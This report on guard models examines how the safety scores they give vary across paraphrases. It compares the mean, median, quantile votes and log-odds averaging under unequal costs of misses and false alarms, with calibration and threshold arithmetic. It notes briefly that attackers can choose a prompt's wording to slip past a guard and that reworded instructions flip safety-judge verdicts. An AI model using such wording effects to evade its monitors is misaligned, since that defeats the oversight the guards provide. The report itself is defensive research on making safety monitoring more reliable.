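# Choosing a summary statistic for safety scores across paraphrases when errors have unequal costs

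## Guard scores, paraphrases and two kinds of error

A guard model scores the safety of prompts sent to an AI system, or of the system's responses, so that the operator can block unsafe text or send it to a reviewer. Most recent guards are themselves language models. The score is a number between 0 and 1. It should depend only on what the text means, but in practice it also depends on the wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of two refusals scored by the same guard. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41. The second score is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the guard labelled a polite refusal unsafe.

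Those two figures are safety scores. Many guards instead give higher scores to unsafe text, and this report does the same from here on. The two refusals then have unsafe scores of 0.02 and 0.59.

An operator who distrusts a single score can have the guard score several paraphrases of a text and combine the results with a summary statistic, such as the mean, median or maximum. If the scores roughly agree, the choice of statistic hardly matters. If most are low and a few are very high, these statistics can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the choice determines whether the text gets through. The choice matters more when one kind of error is worse than the other.

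### From a score to a decision

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical family of guards, built at IBM. For a given risk, such as violence, the model answers Yes (the risk is present) or No. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probabilities of Yes and No also give a score. Some risks, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into harmful output), concern only the prompt, while violence and profanity can appear in both prompts and responses.

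Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the arithmetic for a guard whose first token is "safe" or "unsafe". The network produces a raw number for each of the two words. With u for the raw number of "unsafe" and s for that of "safe", the unsafe score is

p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

and the system flags the text if p is at least as large as a decision threshold. Rearranging the formula gives log(p/(1 − p)) = u − s. The left-hand side is the log-odds of p, so the log-odds is simply the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" before the formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. On this scale, scores near the ends lie further apart. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a step of 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a step of only 0.04.

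Operators set the threshold at different values. Wang and Li offer presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower threshold catches more borderline unsafe text but also flags more safe text. The Bangla-language guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt at 0.43 or above, or at 0.35 where catching more harm matters. It also has a third outcome, review, for prompts that fall short of refusal but whose category the classifier can't assign with confidence. Some guards have no adjustable threshold. Wang and Li point out that Qwen3Guard outputs its verdict as text, with a strict and a loose mode for controversial material.

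A score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the text is unsafe only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the texts it scores 0.3 are unsafe. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by sorting the texts into bins by score, taking the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of texts that are unsafe, and averaging the gaps, weighting each by the number of texts in its bin. A second measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. Lower values are better for both measures.

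A guard can classify well and still give poor probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards on F1, which falls as either kind of error increases, and finds WildGuard almost level with the leader, LLaDA-Guard, at 84.83 against 84.91. But WildGuard does clearly worse on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures the quality of the probabilities. This matters for any rule that treats a score as a probability, including averaging the scores and setting the threshold from the error costs.

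### Why one text gets several scores

A single score depends on both what the text says and how it happens to be phrased. Scoring several phrasings is meant to separate these effects, and there are two things one can rephrase.

A content paraphrase rewords the text under judgment. Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rephrase each response, then asked the same model whether the meaning had stayed the same. When they tested this filter on sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity, the raters had considered only 64% of the pairs it accepted nearly equivalent, although it did better when they kept only its most confident acceptances. In one of their examples, "Don't let anyone in" has an unsafe score of 0.79 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" has one of 0.10 (both converted from safety scores). But the second sentence lets authorized people in, so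 some of that gap may come from the difference in meaning.

An instruction paraphrase rewords the judging model's instructions and leaves the judged text unchanged. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Charles Weng, Li and Martin (2026) wrote 15 versions of one safety question for models that take images as well as text. Some versions allow only the letter U or S, for unsafe or safe, and others allow a short reason after the letter. The labels mean the same thing in all 15, and the letter always comes first. Across seven models and two benchmarks, the 15 scores for one input had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 on average, which is easily enough to move a score across a threshold. The permitted format explains little of this variation, since 87% of the variance arose among wordings that allowed the same kind of answer.

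Rewording a safety policy can have the same effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Shihao Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language models a policy and a log of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy, for instance by changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" or moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators certified that each rewrite was equivalent. They also measured how often verdicts changed when the prompt stayed identical, and subtracted that background rate. The rewrites still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no flips beyond the background rate, so stronger models may be less affected. In Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark under the original instructions and 49% under a paraphrase.

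How to interpret a spread of scores depends on whether the instructions or the text varies. If only the instructions vary, and they are equivalent, the text has one right answer and all of the spread comes from the model. If the text varies, the right answer may change slightly with it. Control over the wording also differs, because a person trying to get a harmful request past a guard can choose how to phrase the request but usually can't change the operator's instructions.

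### Deciding about a text, or training the guard

A summary of the scores has two different uses. One is at run time, when the system scores several paraphrases, reduces the scores to one number, compares that number with the threshold and acts. This leaves the guard unchanged but requires extra computation on every text. The full version of the procedure that Charles Weng and colleagues tested uses 15 queries per text instead of one.

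In training, the summary statistic serves as a target. The trainer computes it for a set of paraphrases and adjusts the guard until its score for every paraphrase is close to that value. After training, one query per text should be enough. Pinneri and Louizos train guards this way, using the skew of the scores to choose which quantile is the target. Their earlier workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, used paraphrases only to measure the inconsistency in guard scores.

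A poor summary at run time produces a wrong decision about one text. A biased training target is worse because it shifts the scores the guard will give to unseen texts. A statistic that does well in one job may therefore do badly in the other. Pinneri and Louizos opposed the mean and Charles Weng and colleagues favoured it, but both can be right, because Pinneri and Louizos were setting training targets from content paraphrases, while Weng and colleagues were averaging over instruction paraphrases at run time.

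### Misses and false alarms

A guard makes a miss when it passes an unsafe text and a false alarm when it flags a safe one. Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they make each error. Hu tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guards on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 10% and missed 54%. ShieldGemma 9B, a dedicated guard, had similar rates to OLMo, with 4% false alarms and 50% misses, though its policy covers only four types of harm and the benchmarks cover more.

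The cost ratio r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. A miss may give someone working instructions for hurting people. A false alarm may withhold a useful answer, silence a user or add to a reviewer's queue. In many deployments r is therefore well above 1, but it need not be, and it depends heavily on what happens after a flag. *PGuard* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a fast guard scores all traffic and passes only flagged content to a slower reasoning model. A false alarm by the fast guard then leads only to one extra check, so r is large at that stage. If a flag blocks the text outright and the user can't appeal, false alarms do more damage and r is lower. It can drop below 1 if the harm being screened for is mild.

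Even with a high r, false alarms can make up most of the bill, because unsafe text is often rare. When Padhi and colleagues ran an early version of their guard over 11,000 model responses, using prompts from a dataset about harmlessness, it classed only 409 of the responses as unsafe. Hu combines rarity and cost in one formula. If a share π of texts is harmful, the average cost per text, counted in false alarms, is

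(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × r × miss rate.

At the error rates Hu measured, with r = 4 and 200 harmful texts out of 10,000, OLMo-2-7B would produce about 960 false alarms and 108 misses, for a total cost of roughly 1,390. Qwen2.5-32B, a far more accurate model with a false-alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%, would produce about 1,820 false alarms and 17 misses, for roughly 1,890. OLMo has the lower total cost even though it misses more than half of the harmful texts. If half of the 10,000 texts were harmful, the totals would be about 11,300 for OLMo and 2,700 for Qwen. The exact figures are uncertain because error rates on benchmark items may not hold for real traffic, but the reversal is large and occurs with r fixed at 4.

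### Nine scores for one text

Suppose a guard scores nine paraphrases of one text and returns these unsafe scores, in ascending order:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.70, 0.92

Suppose also that a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, so r = 4.

Most of the scores are low, with a thin tail stretching up towards 1, so the distribution has a right, or positive, skew. A left, or negative, skew means the long tail is on the low side. Converting safety scores into unsafe scores reverses the distribution, so a right skew in a paper that reports safety scores is a left skew here.

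One way to put a number on skew uses quantiles. The quantile at level q is the value that a share q of the scores do not exceed. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, and the maximum is the quantile at level 1. The quartiles Q1 and Q3 are the quantiles at levels 0.25 and 0.75. The statistician Arthur Bowley's measure of skew compares the distances from the median to the two quartiles:

Bowley's skewness = (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1)

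Bowley's skewness runs from −1 to +1. For example, quartiles of 0.2 and 0.6 around a median of 0.3 give (0.6 + 0.2 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.5, a clear right skew. In the encyclopedia entry *Skewness*, von Hippel (2010) notes that the formula resists outliers better than the standard measure, which cubes each value's distance from the mean. It does so because it uses only the quartiles and the median. For a safety application, this is a drawback as well as a benefit. In the list above, Q3 is 0.35, so Bowley's skewness would be the same whether the two top scores were 0.36 and 0.37 or both 0.99.

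Von Hippel also warns that the choice of quartiles is arbitrary, and that the formula can get the direction of the skew wrong when values bunch together. For example, if a coin lands heads 9% of the time, the number of heads in ten tosses has a distribution with a long right tail. But its lower quartile is 0 and its median and upper quartile are both 1, so Bowley's skewness is −1, the most left-skewed value possible. Guard scores can bunch similarly, with many paraphrases scoring close to 0.

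The guard's nine scores have a mean of 0.297, a median of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.92. From these same scores, an operator with a threshold of 0.25 would flag the text using the mean but pass it using the median. At any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, which covers all the settings mentioned earlier, only the maximum would lead to a flag.

None of these three numbers depends on r, so an operator who wants to account for the four-to-one cost ratio has to either move the threshold or use the ratio to choose which quantile to report.

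## Average the scores and put the costs in the threshold

The operator uses the mean of the paraphrase scores to estimate how likely the text is to be unsafe, and uses the error costs to set the threshold for flagging it. When r = 4, the threshold is 0.2. The nine scores have a mean of 0.297, so the operator flags the text.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

Take a text that has probability p of being unsafe, and count costs in false alarms, so that a miss costs r. Flagging the text is a mistake only if it is safe, so flagging has an expected cost of 1 − p. Passing it is a mistake only if it is unsafe, so passing has an expected cost of r × p. Flagging is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ r × p, which rearranges to

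p ≥ 1 / (1 + r).

Elkan (2001) derives this two-class rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The threshold is 0.5 when the errors cost the same, 0.2 when r = 4 and 0.01 when r = 99. If 0.297 is the right probability for the example text, then at r = 4 passing it has an expected cost of 1.19 false alarms and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.70. On the log-odds scale the threshold is −log r, so at r = 4 the operator flags a text even when the guard's raw number for "unsafe" is up to 1.39 below the one for "safe".

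Conversely, using a threshold t on calibrated scores implies a cost ratio r of (1 − t)/t. Wang and Li's presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to cost ratios of about 2.3, 1 and 0.43, so the highest preset makes sense only for someone who thinks a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss.

Elkan's general version also allows correct decisions to have a cost. This matters when a flag sends the text to a reviewer, who spends the same time on it whether or not it is unsafe. If a review costs 1 and a miss costs 5, a miss costs only 4 more than a correct flag, so r should be 4, not 5, and the threshold 0.2 instead of 0.17. Elkan finds a similar error in the cost table of a well-known dataset on German bank loans. The table charges the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

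The threshold itself doesn't depend on how rare unsafe text is, but p does. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the share of unsafe texts changes from b to b′. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the correction is

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose a guard is calibrated on a benchmark where half the texts are unsafe, but only 2% of the operator's traffic is. Correcting for this difference turns a score of 0.297 into a probability below 0.01. Even the highest of the nine scores, 0.92, becomes 0.19, which is just under the threshold. The correction assumes that the safe and unsafe texts in the traffic resemble the safe and unsafe texts in the benchmark, which is rarely quite true. Still, an operator who uses the scores without this correction will flag far too many texts.

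### When the mean is the right probability

The rule takes one probability, but the guard has produced nine. If the operator has no reason to trust one wording over another, it is natural to average the expected costs over the nine scores. The average cost of passing the text is then r times the mean score, and the average cost of flagging it is 1 minus the mean score. Choosing the action with the lower average cost therefore means comparing the mean score with 1/(1 + r). This works for the mean but not the median because both costs are linear functions of p.

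The laws of probability also support averaging. If one of the wordings produces the correct probability, and each is equally likely to be that one, then the overall probability that the text is unsafe is the mean of the scores.

The assumption that all wordings are equally informative fits instruction paraphrases best, since the operator's choice among them is nearly arbitrary. It fits poorly when an attacker has chosen the wording of the judged text.

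Averaging also works poorly when the scores draw on separate evidence. Suppose half of all texts are unsafe, and two calibrated guards using independent clues both give a text a score of 0.8. Combining the clues by Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.94, but the mean is still 0.8. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average is underconfident, meaning too close to the middle, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the size of the error is proportional to the average disagreement among the forecasts.

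That result concerns forecasts that start out calibrated, so it doesn't count against using the mean for overconfident ones. Averaging pushes overconfident forecasts in the right direction, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits Hora with showing in 2004, both in theory and on data, that the average can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. Guards are usually overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence of 90% or more, far more often than their accuracy justified.

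### What averaging guarantees

The NLL of a score p is −log p if the text is unsafe and −log(1 − p) if it is safe. Both curves are convex, which means that a straight line joining two points on the curve never runs below it. By Jensen's inequality, the NLL of the mean score is therefore no higher than the average NLL of the individual scores, whichever label is correct. Mattei and Garreau (2023) make this argument in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* and extend it to show that if the scores are interchangeable, adding another one never increases the expected loss of their mean.

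For the nine scores, the mean has a lower penalty than a single score does on average. If the text is unsafe, the penalty is 1.22 for the mean and averages 1.66 for a single score. If the text is safe, they are 0.35 and 0.55. The median can do worse on average than a score picked at random, and it does here if the text is unsafe, with a penalty of 1.90.

Jensen's inequality doesn't show that the mean is better than every alternative, though. NLL is also convex on the log-odds scale, so averaging the log-odds has the same guarantee. The inequality also doesn't apply to the operator's eventual costs from misses and false alarms, because those costs jump at the threshold and so aren't convex.

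Mattei and Garreau illustrate the difference with a network that classifies images of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. They ran it many times with random parts switched off and averaged the outputs. As they averaged more runs, NLL fell steadily, but accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that the long-run average would get right and fell on those it would get wrong. Averaging makes a guard's verdict more stable, even if its typical score is on the wrong side of the threshold and the verdict is therefore wrong.

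### Fifteen wordings and seven models

Jensen's inequality only relates the mean score to the average wording. A harder test is to compare the mean with the best wording, and Charles Weng and colleagues did this with their 15 instruction paraphrases. They tested seven models on two benchmarks, UnsafeBench and HoliSafe-Bench, which makes 14 model-benchmark pairs. The models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, InternVL, Gemma, MiniCPM and Llama families. UnsafeBench has 2,037 test images, of which 38% are unsafe. HoliSafe-Bench has 4,031 inputs that combine an image with a question, and 43% are unsafe.

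For each pair, the researchers picked the best of the 15 prompts using the test labels, which no operator would have. The mean, which uses no labels, still had lower NLL than that prompt on 13 of the 14 pairs and lower ECE on 10. The average NLL across the pairs was 0.684 for the mean and 1.373 for a prompt chosen at random beforehand.

The gap is so large because the single prompts were badly overconfident. For a typical prompt, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 to 34 percentage points, depending on the pair. On UnsafeBench, Gemma with a typical prompt had 75% accuracy and 99% average confidence, and nearly all of its mistakes had confidence above 0.9.

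In absolute terms the mean did less well. Its NLL of 0.684 was barely better than the 0.693 produced by giving every input a score of 0.5. A better yardstick is a constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in UnsafeBench's training data. The mean had a lower NLL than this constant on UnsafeBench (0.624 against 0.666) but a higher one on HoliSafe-Bench (0.743 against 0.685). A constant score is useless for deciding what to flag because it is the same for every input, but the comparison shows how poor the single-prompt probabilities were to begin with.

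Weng and colleagues also compared 13 ways of combining the 15 scores without labels. These are the ones closest to the choices in this report:

| Way of combining the scores | Pairs with the lowest NLL (of 14) | Average rank (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 1.86 |
| Mean with more weight on confident scores | 0 | 2.36 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 1 | 3.07 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 1 | 9.79 |
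| Median, kept at least one millionth away from 0 and 1 | 0 | 10.43 |
| Median | 0 | 11.07 |

The other seven rules all average log-odds in some form, and their average ranks run from 5.50 to 9.86.

To see why the median does so badly, suppose eight of the 15 wordings give an input a score of 0.001 and the other seven give it 0.9. The median is 0.001, the mean of the log-odds converts to a score of 0.066, and the mean is 0.42. If the input is unsafe, the NLL is 6.9 for the median, 2.7 for the log-odds mean and 0.87 for the mean. If it is safe, the NLL is almost zero for the median and 0.55 for the mean. The median therefore has a lower average NLL than the mean only if fewer than about 8% of such inputs are unsafe. In the experiment, single prompts were wrong about half the time on the inputs where the wordings disagreed most, so a score near the middle was usually the better choice.

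Very extreme scores make this worse. The researchers capped the penalty for any one input at about 27.6, so a median very close to 0 on an unsafe input could be penalized as much as dozens of ordinary mistakes. Keeping the median at least a millionth away from 0 and 1 halves the maximum penalty, and this change alone improved the median's average rank.

These ranks measure the quality of the probabilities, not the decisions, and a prompt can do well on one and badly on the other. For Qwen3-VL-8B in the same paper, the single prompt with the lowest NLL on the training data misclassified 59% of the inputs, compared with 31% for a typical prompt. Its NLL was low because it was rarely very confident when it was wrong. The mean didn't have this problem, but it ranked inputs from safest to least safe only modestly better than a typical prompt did, beating it on nine of the 14 pairs. Most of the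 improvement from averaging came from reducing excess confidence.

### Probabilities or log-odds

Averaging the log-odds of the nine scores and converting back gives 0.247, compared with 0.297 for the ordinary mean. At r = 4 the threshold is 0.2, so the operator flags the text either way. At r = 3 the threshold is 0.25, so the operator flags it only when using the ordinary mean.

The ordinary mean and the log-odds mean differ more when one score is extreme. If the lowest score were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the ordinary mean would barely move, from 0.297 to 0.291, but the log-odds mean would fall from 0.247 to 0.141, and the operator would pass the text at r = 4. One wording with a near-zero score can thus outweigh two wordings with scores of 0.70 and 0.92. Likewise, one score very close to 1 can get a harmless text flagged.

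There is some evidence for the log scale. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combine ratings from six language models that judge the quality of summaries, dialogue and other text. They multiply the judges' probabilities, which amounts to averaging on a log scale, and report that this often performs better than ordinary averaging because it favors ratings the judges agree on. They also warn that one judge that gives a rating almost no probability can sharply lower the group's combined probability for that rating.

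The conflict with Weng and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Six different models can draw on different evidence about a text, so their agreement is a reason to be more confident than any one of them. Fifteen paraphrases scored by one model mostly repeat the same evidence. The measures also differ. *JudgeMoE* checks whether the combined ratings rank texts in the same order as human ratings, and that measure does not penalize overconfidence. For paraphrases scored by one overconfident guard, the ordinary mean is the safer choice.

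### The mean and the mode of one judge

Averaging can also help with a single prompt. A language model that rates a response from 1 to 9 gives each of the nine numbers a probability. Most users take the most likely number, called the mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this with the probability-weighted mean by using each to choose between two responses. The mean matched human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judge models, two benchmarks and several ways of asking. When the models scored responses one at a time without explaining their reasoning, the mean raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o.

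Most of the gain comes from ties, so this result isn't general support for means. Llama's mode gave both responses the same rating in 35% of cases. Each tie counted as half correct, and the mean picked the right response in 69% of them, which accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. The same calculation for GPT-4o explains 3.7 of its 4 points. A guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" avoids this problem if it reports a probability and not just a label. For paraphrases, the lesson is only that reducing each score to a label before combining them throws information away.

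Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the mean for responses whose ratings had a long tail on the bad side. This did slightly better than the plain mean, reaching 79.9% for Llama and 88.4% for GPT-4o, even though the task had no special penalty for missing a bad response.

### What labels change

The mean's main attraction is that it needs no labelled examples. With labels, an operator can calibrate a single prompt instead. Weng and colleagues combined each of the 15 prompts with four options: no adjustment, dividing the log-odds by a constant (temperature scaling), stretching and shifting the log-odds (Platt scaling), and fitting a staircase that never steps down (isotonic regression). They chose the best of the 60 combinations on UnsafeBench's 8,109 training images. They then calibrated the mean in the same way and tested everything on both benchmarks without refitting. These are the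 average NLLs over the seven models:

| Method | Queries per input | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no calibration | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Calibrated single prompt | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Calibrated mean | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |

On UnsafeBench, which supplied the labels, the calibrated single prompt beat the calibrated mean for all seven models, at a fifteenth of the running cost. On the other benchmark, the calibrated mean did better for six of the seven. This may be because the search found a prompt that suited UnsafeBench in particular, while the mean depends less on any one wording. An operator with labels from their own traffic therefore has little reason to average, unless the traffic is likely to change.

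Thresholds transferred worse than probabilities did. The researchers set each threshold to catch as many unsafe training images as possible while flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. The uncalibrated mean flagged 6.0% of safe inputs on UnsafeBench's test images. On HoliSafe-Bench it flagged 17.4%, and the range across individual models was 2.6% to 27.0%. A single prompt chosen for the 5% target flagged 16.2%.

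Calibration didn't help. The mean flagged 17.4% with or without it, and the calibrated single prompt flagged 19.5%. The mean's figure stayed the same because the fitted adjustment never changes the order of the scores. If the operator sets the threshold from data, any such adjustment moves the threshold along with the scores and changes no decisions. Weng and colleagues checked 127,428 decisions and found no changes.

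They also compared the uncalibrated methods after the fact at exactly 5% false alarms. On HoliSafe-Bench, the mean caught 21.2% of unsafe inputs and the prompt chosen for the target caught 19.8%. On UnsafeBench, the mean caught 26.8% and the prompt caught 27.7%. Averaging made little difference to how many unsafe inputs the models could catch, and all the methods missed more than 70% of them at this false-alarm rate.

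### Badly calibrated guards and outlying scores

The threshold 1/(1 + r) is only right for calibrated probabilities, and guards' scores aren't calibrated. In tests by Hongfu Liu and colleagues, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, but it was still 14.4%. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE rose to 34.9%, which is much larger than the difference between a threshold of 0.2 and one of 0.3.

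Elkan offers a workaround for classifiers whose scores are too extreme but in roughly the right order. The operator leaves the scores unchanged and uses labelled examples to find the cut-off that corresponds to a true probability of 1/(1 + r). That cut-off might be 0.05 for one guard and 0.4 for another. If the operator prefers calibrated probabilities, the scores should be calibrated after averaging, because Ranjan and Gneiting's result means that averaging calibrated scores would spoil their calibration.

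Both remedies need labels from traffic like the operator's own. Without them, the gains are small and unreliable. Hongfu Liu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on one small benchmark and applied it to the rest, which lowered WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%. Correcting for the guard's verdict on a blank input, which needs no labels, helped several guards but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%.

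Another common complaint about the mean is that outliers move it, though each of nine scores has only a ninth of the weight. If the operator dropped the 0.92 from the example, the mean would fall to 0.219, still high enough to flag the text at r = 4. Dropping the 0.70 as well would lower it to 0.15, and the text would pass. The verdict therefore depends on two high scores out of nine. That is a fault if the guard was reacting to a stray word in those two paraphrases, but a strength if they revealed a harm that the others obscured.

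Weng and colleagues' results give some support for keeping the outliers, since dropping the highest and lowest scores from the mean usually made NLL slightly worse. But they reworded only the instructions, so the result may not carry over to paraphrases of the content or to training targets.

Calibrating the mean cannot recover information about how the scores were spread. If the guard gave another text nine scores of 0.297, that text would have the same mean as the example, so any calibration of the mean would assign both texts the same probability. Yet texts with a few very high scores may be unsafe more often than texts whose scores all agree. To act on that difference, an operator has to record the spread or the upper tail as well as the mean.

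## Take the median or let the paraphrases vote

The median appeals to an operator who distrusts extreme scores, because one bad score hardly changes it. In the nine-score example the median is 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.2 at r = 4, so an operator using the median passes the text, while one using the mean flags it.

### How much the median resists

The median is the number with the smallest total distance to the scores. Moving a guess up by a small step brings it one step closer to every score above it and one step further from every score below it, so the total distance falls as long as more scores lie above the guess than below. The best guess is therefore the middle score. For the nine scores, the total distance is 1.82 from the median and 2.16 from the mean. The mean minimizes the total squared distance, so distant scores affect it more.

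The median depends on how many scores lie on each side of it, but not on how far away they are. Lowering the top score from 0.92 to 0.21 would leave the median at 0.15. The choice between probabilities and log-odds also no longer matters, because both scales put the scores in the same order.

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that must be replaced to move a statistic arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and groups* gives a breakdown point of 1/n for the mean of n values and 1/2 for the median. If adding a constant to every value shifts a statistic by that same constant, its breakdown point cannot exceed 1/2.

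The trimmed mean lies in between. It drops the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest. By the formula in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*, it breaks down when the number of bad scores is one more than the number dropped at each end. For the nine scores this gives:

| Statistic | Value | Bad scores needed to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.297 | 1 |
| Mean after dropping one score from each end | 0.243 | 2 |
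| Mean after dropping two from each end | 0.184 | 3 |
| Mean after dropping three from each end | 0.157 | 4 |
| Median | 0.150 | 5 |

At r = 4, the operator flags the text after dropping one score from each end but passes it after dropping two. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) points out that choosing the amount of trimming well requires knowing how many scores are bad. Trimming the wrong number either leaves bad scores in or discards good ones. Using the median avoids having to choose how many scores to trim.

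Breakdown points exaggerate the difference between the median and the mean for guards, though. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one of nine moves the mean by at most 0.11. A high breakdown point also doesn't stop a single score from changing the verdict. If the 0.05 in the example became 1, the median would rise to 0.20, just enough to flag the text at r = 4. If the 0.92 became 0, the mean would fall to 0.194 and the text would pass.

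In experiments by Acharya and colleagues, the median's advantage over the mean depended on how far bad ratings could fall outside the scale. They had panels of three language models rate responses, then replaced up to half of the ratings with bad ones. They compared the mean with the geometric median, which for a single score is the ordinary median. When the bad ratings could fall far outside the scale, the mean's typical error reached about 4,951 points, against 9.2 for the geometric median. When the bad ratings were zeros or mirror images of the right answer, the gap was at most 0.3 points on scales at least four points wide. When they added only unbiased noise, the mean did slightly better.

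The researchers' software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a judge's output, which happened to 3.4% of ratings on one benchmark and to 33% of those from the smallest judge. In a guard, such a zero would count as a confident "safe". With three scores, the median can tolerate one of these failures, but two would make it zero. An operator who can detect failed queries should rerun or drop them, and then needs the median less.

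### Every quantile is a vote

Comparing the median score with a threshold is the same as taking a majority vote, and using another quantile changes how many alarms the vote needs. If n scores are sorted in ascending order, the kth score exceeds a threshold t exactly when at least n − k + 1 of the scores exceed t.

To prove this, suppose that the kth score exceeds t. The n − k scores after it are at least as large, so at least n − k + 1 scores exceed t. Now suppose that the kth score does not exceed t. Then the k − 1 scores before it don't either, so at most n − k scores exceed t, one fewer than required. The same argument works with "is at least" in place of "exceeds".

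The eighth of nine scores therefore exceeds 0.5 when at least two scores do. In the example two do, 0.70 and 0.92.

| Score reported | Value | Alarms needed to flag | Verdict at 0.5 | Verdict at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.05 | 9 of 9 | Pass | Pass |
| Median (5th) | 0.15 | 5 of 9 | Pass | Pass |
| 7th | 0.35 | 3 of 9 | Pass | Flag |
| 8th | 0.70 | 2 of 9 | Flag | Flag |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 1 of 9 | Flag | Flag |

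*Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a fuller version, known as threshold decomposition, for image filters that replace each pixel with the kth smallest value around it. If the values are whole numbers, the votes at all the thresholds together determine the kth smallest value. For example, the second smallest of 3, 5, 5, 6 and 7 reaches a threshold when at least four of the five values do. At least four reach every threshold up to 5, but only two reach 6, so the second smallest value is 5.

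Voting works even if a guard doesn't return scores. An operator whose guard returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can count the labels and apply any quantile rule at the guard's built-in threshold, but can't calculate the mean score from them.

The equivalence holds only if the quantile is one of the scores. For a quantile at level q, this is the score at position q times the number of scores, rounded up. At level 0.8 with nine scores, it is the eighth score, 0.70. But many software packages interpolate between neighboring scores by default, and a common formula gives 0.49 for the same list. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would then pass a text that the two-alarm rule flags. The median has a similar problem when the number of scores is even, because it is usually the average of the middle two. Using an odd number of paraphrases avoids this.

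### A guarantee from computer vision

Quantiles also have a formal argument in their favor, from work on object detectors, which draw boxes around things in images. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wanted to limit how far an attacker could shift those boxes by slightly altering the pixels. They ran the detector on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and took a percentile of each box coordinate, a method they called percentile smoothing.

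Averaging the coordinates gave weak guarantees. A few extreme outputs can skew a mean, and the guaranteed range for the mean depends on the largest and smallest outputs the detector could ever give. The range for a percentile depends on the outputs near it. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the attacker moves the image by a distance of less than ε. Then the percentile at level p for the attacked image lies between the original image's percentiles at levels

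Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which keeps the attacked median between the original 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

The proof uses the same counting idea as the voting rule. The share of noisy outputs at or below a threshold is an average of zeros and ones, and an earlier theorem limits how much a small change in the image can shift such an average. Limiting the share at the right threshold then limits the percentile.

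The median's advantage over the mean largely disappears for guard scores. Chiang and colleagues say that skewed means are not a problem for classifiers, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the nine example scores were used as the noisy outputs, the paper's settings would keep the mean under attack between 0.02 and 0.82, a slightly narrower range than the median's 0.05 to 0.92.

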